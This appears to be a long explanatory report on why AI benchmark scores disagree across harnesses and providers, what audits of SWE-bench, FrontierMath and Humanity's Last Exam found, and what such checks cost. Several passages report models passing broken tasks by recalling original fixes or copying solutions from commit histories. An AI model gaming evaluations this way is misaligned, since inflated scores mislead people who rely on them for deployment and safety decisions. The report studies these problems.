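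Some gaps between scores for the same model cannot be traced to a specific setting. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch attributes the gap to different settings but cannot say which, because evaluators often do not publish their prompt and temperature. Developers' scores on this benchmark do generally match independent ones.

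### Three scores for one model on MMLU

In 2023, users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that the top model, Meta's LLaMA, scored far lower on MMLU than in Meta's paper. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes running three public implementations of the exam on the same models.

| Implementation | Which answer counts as the model's | LLaMA-65B | Falcon-40B | GPT-NeoX-20B |
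|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, from UC Berkeley | The most probable of the four letters | 63.6% | 55.8% | 26.2% |
| HELM, from Stanford | Whatever the model writes, which must be the right letter | 63.7% | 57.1% | 25.6% |
| EleutherAI's harness, used by the leaderboard | The most probable of the four full answers, letter and text together | 48.8% | 52.7% | 33.3% |

EleutherAI's version lowered the scores of the stronger models and raised those of the weakest, so no fixed correction could have reconciled it with the others. It also ranked Falcon-40B above LLaMA-65B. The prompts also differed slightly, and Hugging Face compared whole implementations, so its figures do not separate the effect of the prompt from that of the answer extraction.

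None of the three methods is plainly a bug, but all three results were called "MMLU". Someone who had reproduced LLaMA-65B perfectly could have measured 48.8%, compared it with the published score of about 63.7%, and concluded that the training had failed. EleutherAI's contributors changed their harness to match the original, and Hugging Face began rerunning the models on a leaderboard that people were already using. The following year, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) introduced a leaderboard that uses standard prompts and publishes every raw prompt and prediction, so outsiders can trace the cause of a gap in scores themselves.

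### Comparing task by task

Suppose a model attempts 200 tasks in two harnesses. It passes 120 in harness A and 104 in harness B.

| | Passes in B | Fails in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes in A | 98 | 22 | 120 |
| Fails in A | 6 | 74 | 80 |
| Total | 104 | 96 | 200 |

The 172 tasks with the same result in both harnesses say nothing about which harness gives higher scores. That leaves 28. If the harnesses were equivalent, each of these tasks would be as likely to favour A as B, like the toss of a coin. The exact McNemar test calculates how often 28 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 22 to 6, in either direction:

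p = 2 × [C(28,0) + C(28,1) + … + C(28,6)] / 2²⁸ = 2 × 499,178 / 268,435,456 ≈ 0.004.

Chance alone would produce such a split about once in 270 comparisons. Someone with only the totals, 60% and 52%, would have to treat them as results from two unrelated sets of tasks and would get p ≈ 0.11. Pairing makes the test more sensitive because an easy task is usually easy in both harnesses, so differences in difficulty mostly cancel out.

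The team can also use the paired results to choose which transcripts to read, even when the totals agree. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 very hard maths problems in OpenAI's web app and six in Epoch AI's own scaffold. Together the two runs solved eight different problems, so they had only four in common.

### Why reruns in one harness come first

GPT-5 Pro might have solved a different six problems even if Epoch AI had run it twice in the same harness. A team needs to know how much the score varies between runs in the first harness before it attributes a gap to the second.

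Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified from three models and two scaffolds. The score for the same setup varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove randomness.

If scores from single runs in each harness have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the gap between one run from each has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points. A gap of up to about 4 points, or two standard deviations, could therefore be noise. Averaging five runs in each harness lowers that limit to about 2 points.

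Reruns also help interpret the list of 28 tasks. Suppose a second run in harness A changes the result on 20 tasks, ten from pass to fail and ten from fail to pass. Then most of the 28 tasks that differ between A and B are probably ones the model sometimes passes and sometimes fails. Someone who compares one pair of transcripts and finds a plausible cause is quite likely explaining a chance difference. It is better to read transcripts from tasks that the model passed in every run of A and failed in every run of B.

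The McNemar test also assumes that each task's result varies independently, but a temporary problem at a provider can spoil many results at once. When Epoch AI tested Grok 4 in July 2025, network errors and timeouts affected 8 of 48 problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the harness sent those problems straight to scoring, where they usually counted as wrong. A rerun on another day can distinguish such an outage from a lasting difference between harnesses, which even a tiny p-value cannot do.

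### Closing the gap one setting at a time

Once a gap is clearly larger than chance would explain, the team can copy B's settings into A one by one until A gives B's score. The grader is the easiest to try first, because the team can apply B's grader to A's stored outputs without running the model again. If three of the eight points disappear, grading accounts for those three. The team then copies the prompt, the limits, the tools and the machine settings, with enough reruns at each step to distinguish a real change from random variation.

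The order in which settings are changed can matter. A larger token budget has no effect if a time limit stops the agent first, so someone who changes only the budget may wrongly rule it out as a cause of the gap. Once the gap has closed, switching each setting back on its own helps catch such cases.

In January 2026, METR revised its tasks and also moved from Vivaria, a harness it had built, to Inspect, which UK AISI develops. GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% in the new estimates, but that figure combines the effects of both changes. To isolate the harness's effect, METR compared five models on the old tasks in both harnesses.

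| Model | 50% horizon in Vivaria | 50% horizon in Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

In a paired test on the task scores, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria than in Inspect, and METR suspects that its scaffold and prompts caused the difference. Sonnet 4.5's time horizon changed by a third between the two harnesses, but the difference in its task scores was not significant. On the new tasks, o3 no longer did worse in Inspect, with time horizons of 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect.

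METR also tested each task separately and found a significant difference on only three. At the usual 5% level, 170 tests could produce eight or nine by chance, so these results show no sign that particular tasks broke in the move. But with only five models per task, the tests could have detected only a large fault.

On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, environments and token limits of its SWE-bench Verified evaluation all at once and reran key models. The changelog in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records that performance improved significantly, so the earlier scores had understated what those models could do. The changelog does not list each change's effect separately.

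gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 scored 68% in Epoch AI's scaffold, compared with 76.3% in OpenAI's own test, and attributes the gap to the scaffold. Two totals cannot establish that. They can rule out one alternative, however. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they do not run reliably on its machines, and 16 tasks could shift a score by at most about 3 points. For GPT-5 Mini, leaving them out changed the score by 0.1.

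### How machine resources shift agent scores

While calibrating its setup for Terminal-Bench 2.0, Anthropic found an infrastructure problem because its scores did not match the official leaderboard. Errors in the computing cluster were causing as many as 6% of tasks to fail, and most of these errors were unrelated to the model's ability.

Each benchmark task comes with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's cluster killed any task as soon as it exceeded this limit, while the leaderboard's machines let tasks exceed it briefly. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports an experiment that tested six settings of the limit and kept the model, harness and tasks the same.

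| Resource limit | Tasks lost to infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strictest limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No clear difference (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Up to three times the recommended amount, extra resources mainly prevented crashes. The score barely moved because the agent would have failed most of the crashed tasks anyway. Beyond that point, success rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, so the extra resources were helping the agent solve tasks. In one task on fitting a statistical model, some models began by installing many Python libraries. With little memory, the installation crashed before they wrote any of the solution, but a model that wrote the mathematics from scratch could continue.

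The strict limit was therefore a fault in the setup, but choosing between a moderate limit and no limit means deciding what to measure. Anthropic recommends setting a guaranteed amount and a separate, higher limit, close enough together that scores at the two are indistinguishable. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, five times the memory added only 1.54 points. Pass rates also seemed to vary with the time of day, though Anthropic did not measure this properly. It advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points on such benchmarks unless the setups are documented and matched.

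### Comparing providers with a reference service

Anyone can host an open model, so several providers may offer nominally the same one. Epoch AI ran popular open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers, changing nothing else, and the results differed between providers for every model. Some providers returned empty answers or cut answers off early. Newer models fared worse than established ones, which is a problem for evaluators who want to publish soon after a release.

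Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, publishes a check for this. The tool sends a provider a fixed set of requests and compares the model's tool calls with those from Moonshot's own service, according to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* reports that in November 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking made 1,958 tool calls on the company's standard service, 1,984 on its faster one, and 1,703 on the provider Fireworks. All 1,703 Fireworks calls were correctly formatted, so checking only the format would have missed that the model made fewer calls there.

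An engineer who ran an earlier Kimi K2 model on the inference engine vLLM got a much worse result, with 218 valid tool calls compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's service. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recounts how the engineer traced the gap. Building the prompt separately and sending it to vLLM as plain text removed most of the failures, which meant that vLLM was assembling the prompt wrongly. There were three faults:

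- vLLM discarded a setting that adds the marker for the start of the model's turn, so the model often continued the user's text instead of replying.
- It converted empty messages into a small data structure, and the code for that structure ended up in the prompt.
- Its parser threw away usable tool calls if their labels did not have exactly the expected form.

After the first two were fixed and Moonshot made other updates to the model's files, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000. The model now attempted 1,325 calls, slightly more than on the reference service, but about a quarter were invalid, often because it called a tool that the request had not offered. Moonshot's service blocks such calls as the model writes them, but vLLM had no equivalent feature, so fixing bugs would not fully close the remaining gap.

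Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a later, extended version of the check. This version first verifies that a provider enforces the right sampling settings, because wrong settings had caused many of the odd scores that users reported. It then runs tests chosen to expose particular faults, such as maths problems with long solutions, which reveal errors too small to show up in short answers. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot also gives providers early access to new models so they can find faults before users do. The check assumes that the reference service is correct, so a provider that copied a fault from it would pass.

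Some serving faults barely change a model's score. AIgazine reports that a bug in Epoch AI's code ran GPT-5 at "medium" reasoning effort in tests labelled "high". After the correction, the high setting scored slightly better, but both settings still scored about 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. A second harness with the correct setting would have given almost the same score, so nobody would have investigated. The number of tokens the model used might have exposed the mistake, because reasoning effort strongly affects it. Artificial Analysis (2025) measured a 23-fold difference in token use between GPT-5's highest and lowest settings.

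### Low baselines in reinforcement learning papers

A gap between harnesses can look like progress if a paper measures its starting model badly. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on using reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. In most of them, the score before training was well below the score reported by the model's developer or a standardised evaluation. In several, even the trained model scored below what others had measured for the original. The likely causes included unsuitable temperatures, output limits that were too short and code that failed to find the model's answers.

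One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that rewarding a model at random raised its score on the maths benchmark MATH-500 by 21.4 points. The paper gave the model's starting score as about 49%, whereas a standardised evaluation gave 64.3%. With the higher starting score, the gain would be only about 6 points.

But that subtraction uses a "before" score from one harness and an "after" score from another. A better harness might have raised both scores equally and left the gain at 21 points. Or training might have taught the model little except to write answers in a form the paper's harness could read, in which case the gain would nearly vanish in a better harness. Running both versions of the model in both harnesses would show which happened. Chandak and colleagues could not do this because, as far as they knew, the papers' trained models had not been released. Their analysis therefore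 shows that the evidence for the claimed gains was weak, but not that the gains were false.

### o3 on FrontierMath: 25% or 10%

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics. The following April, Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, measured about 10%. Gülen (2025) reports in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25 percent, independent test says try 10* that OpenAI had attributed the higher score to "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model did far more computation per problem. OpenAI's December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's.

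The model had changed as well. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* calls the December version "o3-preview", and BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* reports that it ran with more computing power than the version OpenAI released. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI may also have used a stronger scaffold, and notes that OpenAI tested on 180 problems while Epoch tested on 290.

The difference in problem sets is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 solved, and 10% on 290 is 29. If the larger set included the original 180, the released o3 in Epoch AI's setup solved at least 16 fewer of those 180. More computation, a better scaffold or a different model in the higher-scoring run could each explain the difference without a bug in either harness. Both scores may be correct, but only Epoch AI's came from a model that customers could use.

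### What agreement cannot prove

When two harnesses give the same score, neither is likely to have a large fault that the other lacks. But they normally share the tasks and tests, so they also share any faults in them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* corrected errors in 42% of the problems, so two harnesses using the original problems would have agreed on some wrong answers. Similarly, METR's graders that required agents to beat a stated target would have rejected the same outputs in Vivaria and Inspect.

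Shared tests can also be correct but too easy to satisfy. Any harness that runs SWE-bench's tests will accept the patches that maintainers rejected in METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026).

Different harnesses can also share software. Epoch AI runs its evaluations on Inspect, and so does METR, which previously used Vivaria. Agreement between their results is therefore weaker evidence against a bug in Inspect than it would have been before METR switched.

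Agreement between two harnesses is weaker evidence that a score is right if someone adjusted one harness to match the other. Epoch AI notes that evaluators often try different providers until they can reproduce a known score. If that score is wrong, they may reject the correct setups and keep one that repeats the error.

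## What did full audits of major benchmarks find, and did they come in time?

Reviewers audit a benchmark item by item to find faulty tasks, which a comparison of two harnesses would miss because both would use the same tasks. They read each task's instructions, tests and reference solution, and decide whether passing or failing it would be meaningful. Audits of SWE-bench, FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam all found faults in a large share of the tasks, mostly after developers had published scores and others had relied on them.

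### Filtering SWE-bench in 2024

Each SWE-bench task comes from a problem reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix. It does not see the tests, most of which programmers wrote for the original fix or for the rest of the project.

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for tracking dangerous capabilities, but noticed that some tasks looked impossible. It had 93 Python developers review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how much the description left out and on whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed any task that received even one rating of 2 or more.

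OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks under this strict rule or for a few other serious faults. It kept 500 of the remaining 540 or so and released them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, which may explain part of the rise. But scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as expected if the filter had removed impossible tasks.

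Both ratings covered ways a correct solution might fail. A developer who noticed that a wrong solution might pass could report it only in a free-text comment.

### A test that required an unmentioned name

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers judged 59.4% of the tasks to be flawed, although all 138 had passed the 2024 filter.

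One flawed task, pylint-4551, concerns pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of Python code. A user complained that it ignored type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The fix put part of the work in a new function called `get_annotation`. The tests import that function by name at the top of the file, but the complaint doesn't mention it. If a model's code draws the right diagram but uses a different name for the function, Python stops with an import error before running any test in the file, while the reference solution passes.

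The engineers found over-strict tests like this one in 35.5% of the audited tasks. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description left out. For example, one SWE-bench task is based on a fix to the mathematics library SymPy that dealt with three reported problems. The task describes only one of them, but its tests cover all three.

OpenAI chose tasks that o3 found difficult, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. It does give a minimum:

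0.594 × 138 ≈ 82 flawed tasks

82 / 500 = 16.4%.

The true share is higher if any of the other 362 tasks are flawed. The audit was especially likely to miss tests that accept wrong solutions, because o3 could pass such tests consistently, and OpenAI would then have left those tasks out of the audit.

### Passing tasks that looked impossible

A model that failed all 82 flawed tasks could score at most 83.6% on SWE-bench Verified. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reports that the evaluation company Vals AI measured 95% for Claude Fable 5. If that score covers all 500 tasks, the model failed only 25, so it passed at least 57 of the flawed ones.

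Models can pass some of these tasks by remembering the original fix. GPT-5.2 had already solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` in the web framework Django, although the task description does not explicitly specify it. In its chain of thought, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter around that time.

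To see how widespread this was, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. All three models reproduced exact details of some tasks or their fixes. Gemini did this for one task when given only the task's identification number. A higher score could therefore mean that a model had seen more of the fixes during training.

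OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which uses longer tasks from public and private projects. It had tested Pro for memorised solutions and found fewer and milder cases than in Verified. But OpenAI did not mention an audit of Pro's tests in its announcement, even though faulty tests were one of its two reasons for abandoning Verified.

### Two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro

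In July 2026, about five months later, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Besides overly strict tests and missing requirements, it found tests that checked too little and descriptions that misled models. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the description specified one space and the hidden test required two.

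OpenAI first used an automatic filter to check the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and it flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then had those tasks reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents that had access to the project's code and could run tests examined each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five software engineers assessed each task, forming their own opinion before seeing the filter's analysis.

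| | Agents with a researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Share of all 731 tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Share of all tasks whose tests check too little | 4.1% | 9.4% |

The engineers' judgments matched 74% of the fault categories that the agents had assigned. OpenAI does not report how often the two reviews agreed that a task was broken at all, but the totals give a range. Between 163 (200 + 249 − 286) and 200 tasks must be on both lists, so the reviews gave the same verdict on between 57% and 83% of the flagged tasks. Even at 83%, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only 0.51.

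The engineers' total is also hard to interpret. OpenAI says that "not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a flagged task, yet they left 37 of the 286 flagged tasks off their list. They may have considered those faults too mild to count.

### How a model scored 80.3% on Pro

The best score on Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to Tech Jack Solutions, the higher figure is Anthropic's own result for Claude Fable 5. That score is equivalent to about 587 passes and 144 failures. Even if every failure was on a broken task, the model passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks the agents listed as broken, or 105 of the 249 the engineers listed.

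The model passed some of these tasks because their tests check too little and accept incomplete solutions. But the agents found only about 30 tasks with such tests and the engineers about 69, so on either list the model must also have passed dozens of tasks with other faults. It may have guessed some hidden requirements, such as a function name that follows the project's usual style, and remembered others.

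Some models had also copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which led Artificial Analysis to remove Pro from its coding index in mid-June, The Decoder reports. After it substituted another benchmark, DeepSWE, the index score of GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex rose from 65 to 76, overtaking Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code at 73. GPT-5.5's index score had been lowered by its 31 on Pro, which was far below its scores on the other tests. The change in ranking does not show which benchmark was more accurate, since two sound benchmarks can also rank models differently.

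### What the filter may have missed

OpenAI's engineers and agents reviewed only the 286 flagged tasks, so the 30% estimate treats the other 445 as sound. The filter used failed attempts as evidence, so it could miss tests that accept incomplete work, because they produce few failures. The engineers also found more than twice as many of these tests as the agents did, which suggests that models have trouble recognising them.

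Reviewing a random sample of the 445 unflagged tasks would show about how many broken ones the filter had missed. If engineers reviewed 59 and found none broken, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the 445, or 22 tasks, were broken. OpenAI does not report taking such a sample.

Gabor, in *Every Benchmark is Broken*, describes a smaller audit that also began with a model. The developers of Terminal-Bench 2 had spent an average of three hours of human review on each task and had used an agent to look for ways to cheat. Gabor then gave Claude Opus 4.5 the instructions, files, reference solution and tests for every task, and asked it to rate the tests from 1 to 5. It gave 15 tasks a 3 or lower. Gabor confirmed faults in ten, rejected two as false alarms and lacked the expertise to judge the other three.

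In one confirmed case, the reference solution broke the instructions. It accepted certain internet addresses with leading zeros, and the tests included no such addresses. Gabor thought the tasks with higher ratings were generally fine, but gave no count of the faults the model had missed.

### FrontierMath: from 2% to 42%

FrontierMath originally had 350 problems, with 300 in Tiers 1–3 and 50 harder ones in Tier 4. When Epoch AI released the benchmark, it estimated that 7% of the problems had errors. In October 2025, Epoch AI wrote in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* that it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and, to be cautious, allowed for 10%.

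Epoch AI then audited the whole benchmark with the help of AI. By the counts in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), released on 12 June, 42% of the problems needed correcting or removing.

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

The 2% counted only errors that somebody had noticed, so it was not an estimate of all the errors. The original estimate of 7% is more worrying because, if it came from reviewing the problems, the reviewers recognised only about one fault in six. Reviewing more problems in the same way would not have corrected the underestimate.

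A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist hours to solve, and someone who hasn't solved it may not be able to tell that the stored answer is wrong. By 2026, models could solve many of the problems, which probably made the audit possible. In May, Epoch AI posted a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that the AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that a thorough human review would follow. The final share was higher, so the human reviewers apparently found errors that the AI-assisted review had missed.

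Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores on the corrected version are "higher across the board" and that the ranking of models is similar. Claude Fable 5 leads with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) compares GPT-5.5's Tier 4 scores, about 35% on the old version of the benchmark and 72.5% on the new one. The two figures come from different reports, so the settings may also have differed. If GPT-5.5 had failed every faulty problem in the old version, it would have scored about 57% on the sound ones. With so few problems, chance could account for the rest of the rise.

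The audit also undermines Epoch AI's October estimate of what models could do. Epoch had combined 127 runs of various models, which together solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, or 57%. It estimated that these models would reach at most 70% however often they tried. It attributed 10 points of the remaining 30 to errors and the other 20 to problems that were probably too hard.

But 43% of the problems in those tiers had errors, and 43% had never been solved. The two groups may differ, since a model can sometimes pass a faulty problem. Still, errors could account for all of the 20 points that Epoch attributed to difficulty.

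### Humanity's Last Exam

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many subjects. Gabor recounts that researchers at FutureHouse had earlier judged about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers likely to be wrong.

Experts checked each question, answer and explanation, and several models attempted the question eight times as a cross-check. Zhai and colleagues accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 using repairs that two expert teams had proposed independently, and could not settle the remaining 689. These figures overstate the effect on scores, because some revisions changed only the explanation, which graders ignore.

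The scores give a better estimate. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the text-only questions whose wording or answer had changed, and 10 points on the text-only exam as a whole. Dividing 10 by 38 suggests that about a quarter of all the text-only questions had errors that could affect a score.

All seven models in the published comparison gained between 7.8 and 11.5 points. Their order stayed the same except that one tie was broken, but Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9.

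Using models in an audit can bias the corrected scores upward. If several models make the same mistake and this leads the auditors to adopt it as the new answer, those models' scores rise just as they would after a real correction. Zhai and colleagues left final decisions to human experts, which reduces this risk.

### Who had already used the old scores?

OpenAI's 2024 filtering of SWE-bench came closest to being in time, because OpenAI did it while adapting the benchmark for its Preparedness Framework. But SWE-bench had been public since 2023, and its scores had understated what agents could do.

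Developers then reported SWE-bench Verified scores at model launches for about 18 months before OpenAI's second audit. Some safety assessments also used the benchmark. OpenAI included it among its tests for a "medium" level of risk from autonomous models, and Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* lists a hard subset of it among the evaluations for the company's threshold on autonomous AI research. Over-strict tests lower scores and could delay safeguards, while memorised solutions raise scores and could trigger safeguards early. Nobody has shown that either changed a decision.

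OpenAI had included SWE-Bench Pro scores in its launch results and had recommended that other developers use the benchmark. Artificial Analysis had included the scores in its index. OpenAI says that results from its evaluations inform deployment and safety decisions, but it does not name a decision that relied on SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card lists other tests, including Monorepo-Bench and MLE-Bench, for the risk of AI improving itself.

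The old FrontierMath scores supported claims about progress, starting with OpenAI's 25% for o3. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4 of the uncorrected problems. Epoch AI had also used the old scores to forecast that models would reach 70% in the first half of 2026.

Developers and commentators cited Humanity's Last Exam as evidence of how well models reason both before and after the audit. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports Fable 5's 53% as the highest score yet recorded, apparently on the original questions.

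### Correcting the published scores

Gabor suggests releasing small corrected versions of a benchmark, so that evaluators need to rerun only the changed tasks. In reply, a benchmark maintainer objected that frequent changes make results harder to compare over time, and that older models often can't be retested because companies have withdrawn them.

Saved answers let evaluators correct some scoring errors without rerunning models. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that Epoch found two faulty Tier 4 problems in January 2026 while evaluating GPT-5.2 Pro. One problem had a faulty grader, so Epoch regraded its saved answers, and five models gained a point. The other had an error in its statement, which meant models had to attempt the corrected version. Epoch reran it only for models that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, so lower-scoring models had no chance to earn the point.

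## What do the checks cost at frontier scale, and when should one delay a decision?

A check can use computing and experts' time and delay a decision, in amounts that vary from check to check. Running an agent suite a second time uses a lot of computing but may finish overnight, while an expert checking a few hard tasks uses almost no computing but may need a week.

### Running an agent suite once

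Artificial Analysis ranks models with an index of nine evaluations, many of which require the model to act as an agent. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that Anthropic's strongest public model, at maximum effort, costs an average of $26.54 per task and takes 44 minutes.

The page doesn't give a total cost for the whole index, but it can be roughly estimated from the token counts. The model wrote 275 million tokens, which cost $11,000 at $40 per million. It also read 28.3 billion tokens, about 100 for each one it wrote, because an agent rereads its history at every step. Input normally costs $8 per million tokens, but text that the provider has already stored costs 98% less. The input therefore cost about $4,500 if all of it was stored and $226,000 if none was, so the total was between about $15,500 and $237,000. It was probably near the bottom of that range, since most of an agent's history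 stays the same from one step to the next. If 5% of the input was not stored, the run cost about $27,000.

In 2025, the Princeton-led Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts with nine models and nine benchmarks. That is $1.84 per attempt, about a fourteenth of what an attempt with Fable 5.2 currently costs.

Longer tasks explain part of the rise. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* put the cost of testing that OpenAI model on an older version of the index at $3,013.30, or $1.67 per task. By late October, testing the same model on a new version with harder tasks cost $6.24 per task (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

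A team that only wants to know whether its harness works can spend much less by running the model at low effort. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $0.98 per task at low effort and $10.04 at maximum effort. Its score is lower, at 35 instead of 58, but that does not matter for finding crashed tools and unreadable answers. A low-effort run can, however, miss faults that only strong agents reach, such as the overly strict answer intervals in CORE-Bench.

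Some individual tasks are expensive enough to justify their own checks. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a task in which METR had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model, with a budget of up to $10,000. Running a reference solution first costs very little and can reveal a grading error that would waste that money.

### Having a model read the transcripts

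Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists input prices of $2 per million tokens for GPT-6.2 Sol and $8 for the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra. At those prices, reading everything Fable 5.2 wrote would cost $550 with Sol or $2,200 with Astra, which is 4% or 14% of the lowest estimate for the run itself. The model would also need to read the tool results, which would add to the cost.

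These prices support Kirgis and colleagues' argument that reading transcripts is cheaper than running more attempts. But the researchers acknowledge that reading can become prohibitively expensive if a frontier model reads million-token transcripts several times while people refine the rubric. With Astra, reading 1,000 such transcripts once costs $8,000, so trying ten versions of a rubric on all of them would cost $80,000. Trying the ten versions on 50 transcripts and then using the final one on all 1,000 would cost $12,000.

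*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) reports that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. A measurement that costs $1,000 today might cost less than $100 a year from now. But evaluators may not spend less, because they keep moving to newer models and longer tasks.

### Paying experts

OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench and its successors show how much human work a full review takes. OpenAI gives the number of reviewers per task for all three audits, though the number for the third is in a later report.

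| Audit | Tasks | Reviewers per task | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, 2024 | 1,699 | 3 | 5,097 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 2026 | 138 | At least 6 | At least 828 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, 2026 | 286 | 5 | 1,430 |

OpenAI has not published what any of this cost or how long a review took, and no other lab seems to have published the cost of such an audit. METR assumed $150 an hour for expert work in its study of the training task. At that rate, and with a guess of one hour per review, the SWE-Bench Pro reviews would have cost about $215,000 and the 2024 reviews about $765,000. At 15 minutes per review, they would have cost a quarter as much.

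Hiring more people shortens the delay without changing the total cost, because each review is short and independent of the others. Twenty engineers could finish 1,430 hours of reviewing in less than two working weeks.

Day-long tasks are harder to speed up. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now succeed half the time on checkable tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. To find these models' limits, evaluators need tasks at least that long, and they need people to complete the tasks to measure how long they take.

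*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a personal post by a METR staff member, estimates the price of these human trials. Having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting task design. That implies over $300 an hour, twice the rate METR assumed elsewhere, so the estimate may include more than wages. Hiring more people also wouldn't shorten a trial below four working days, because one person has to complete the whole task.

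Computing is a small part of the cost of such tasks. *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting …*, another post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that frontier models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost. For a 32-hour task, a model would cost about $144, compared with $4,800 for a person paid $150 an hour.

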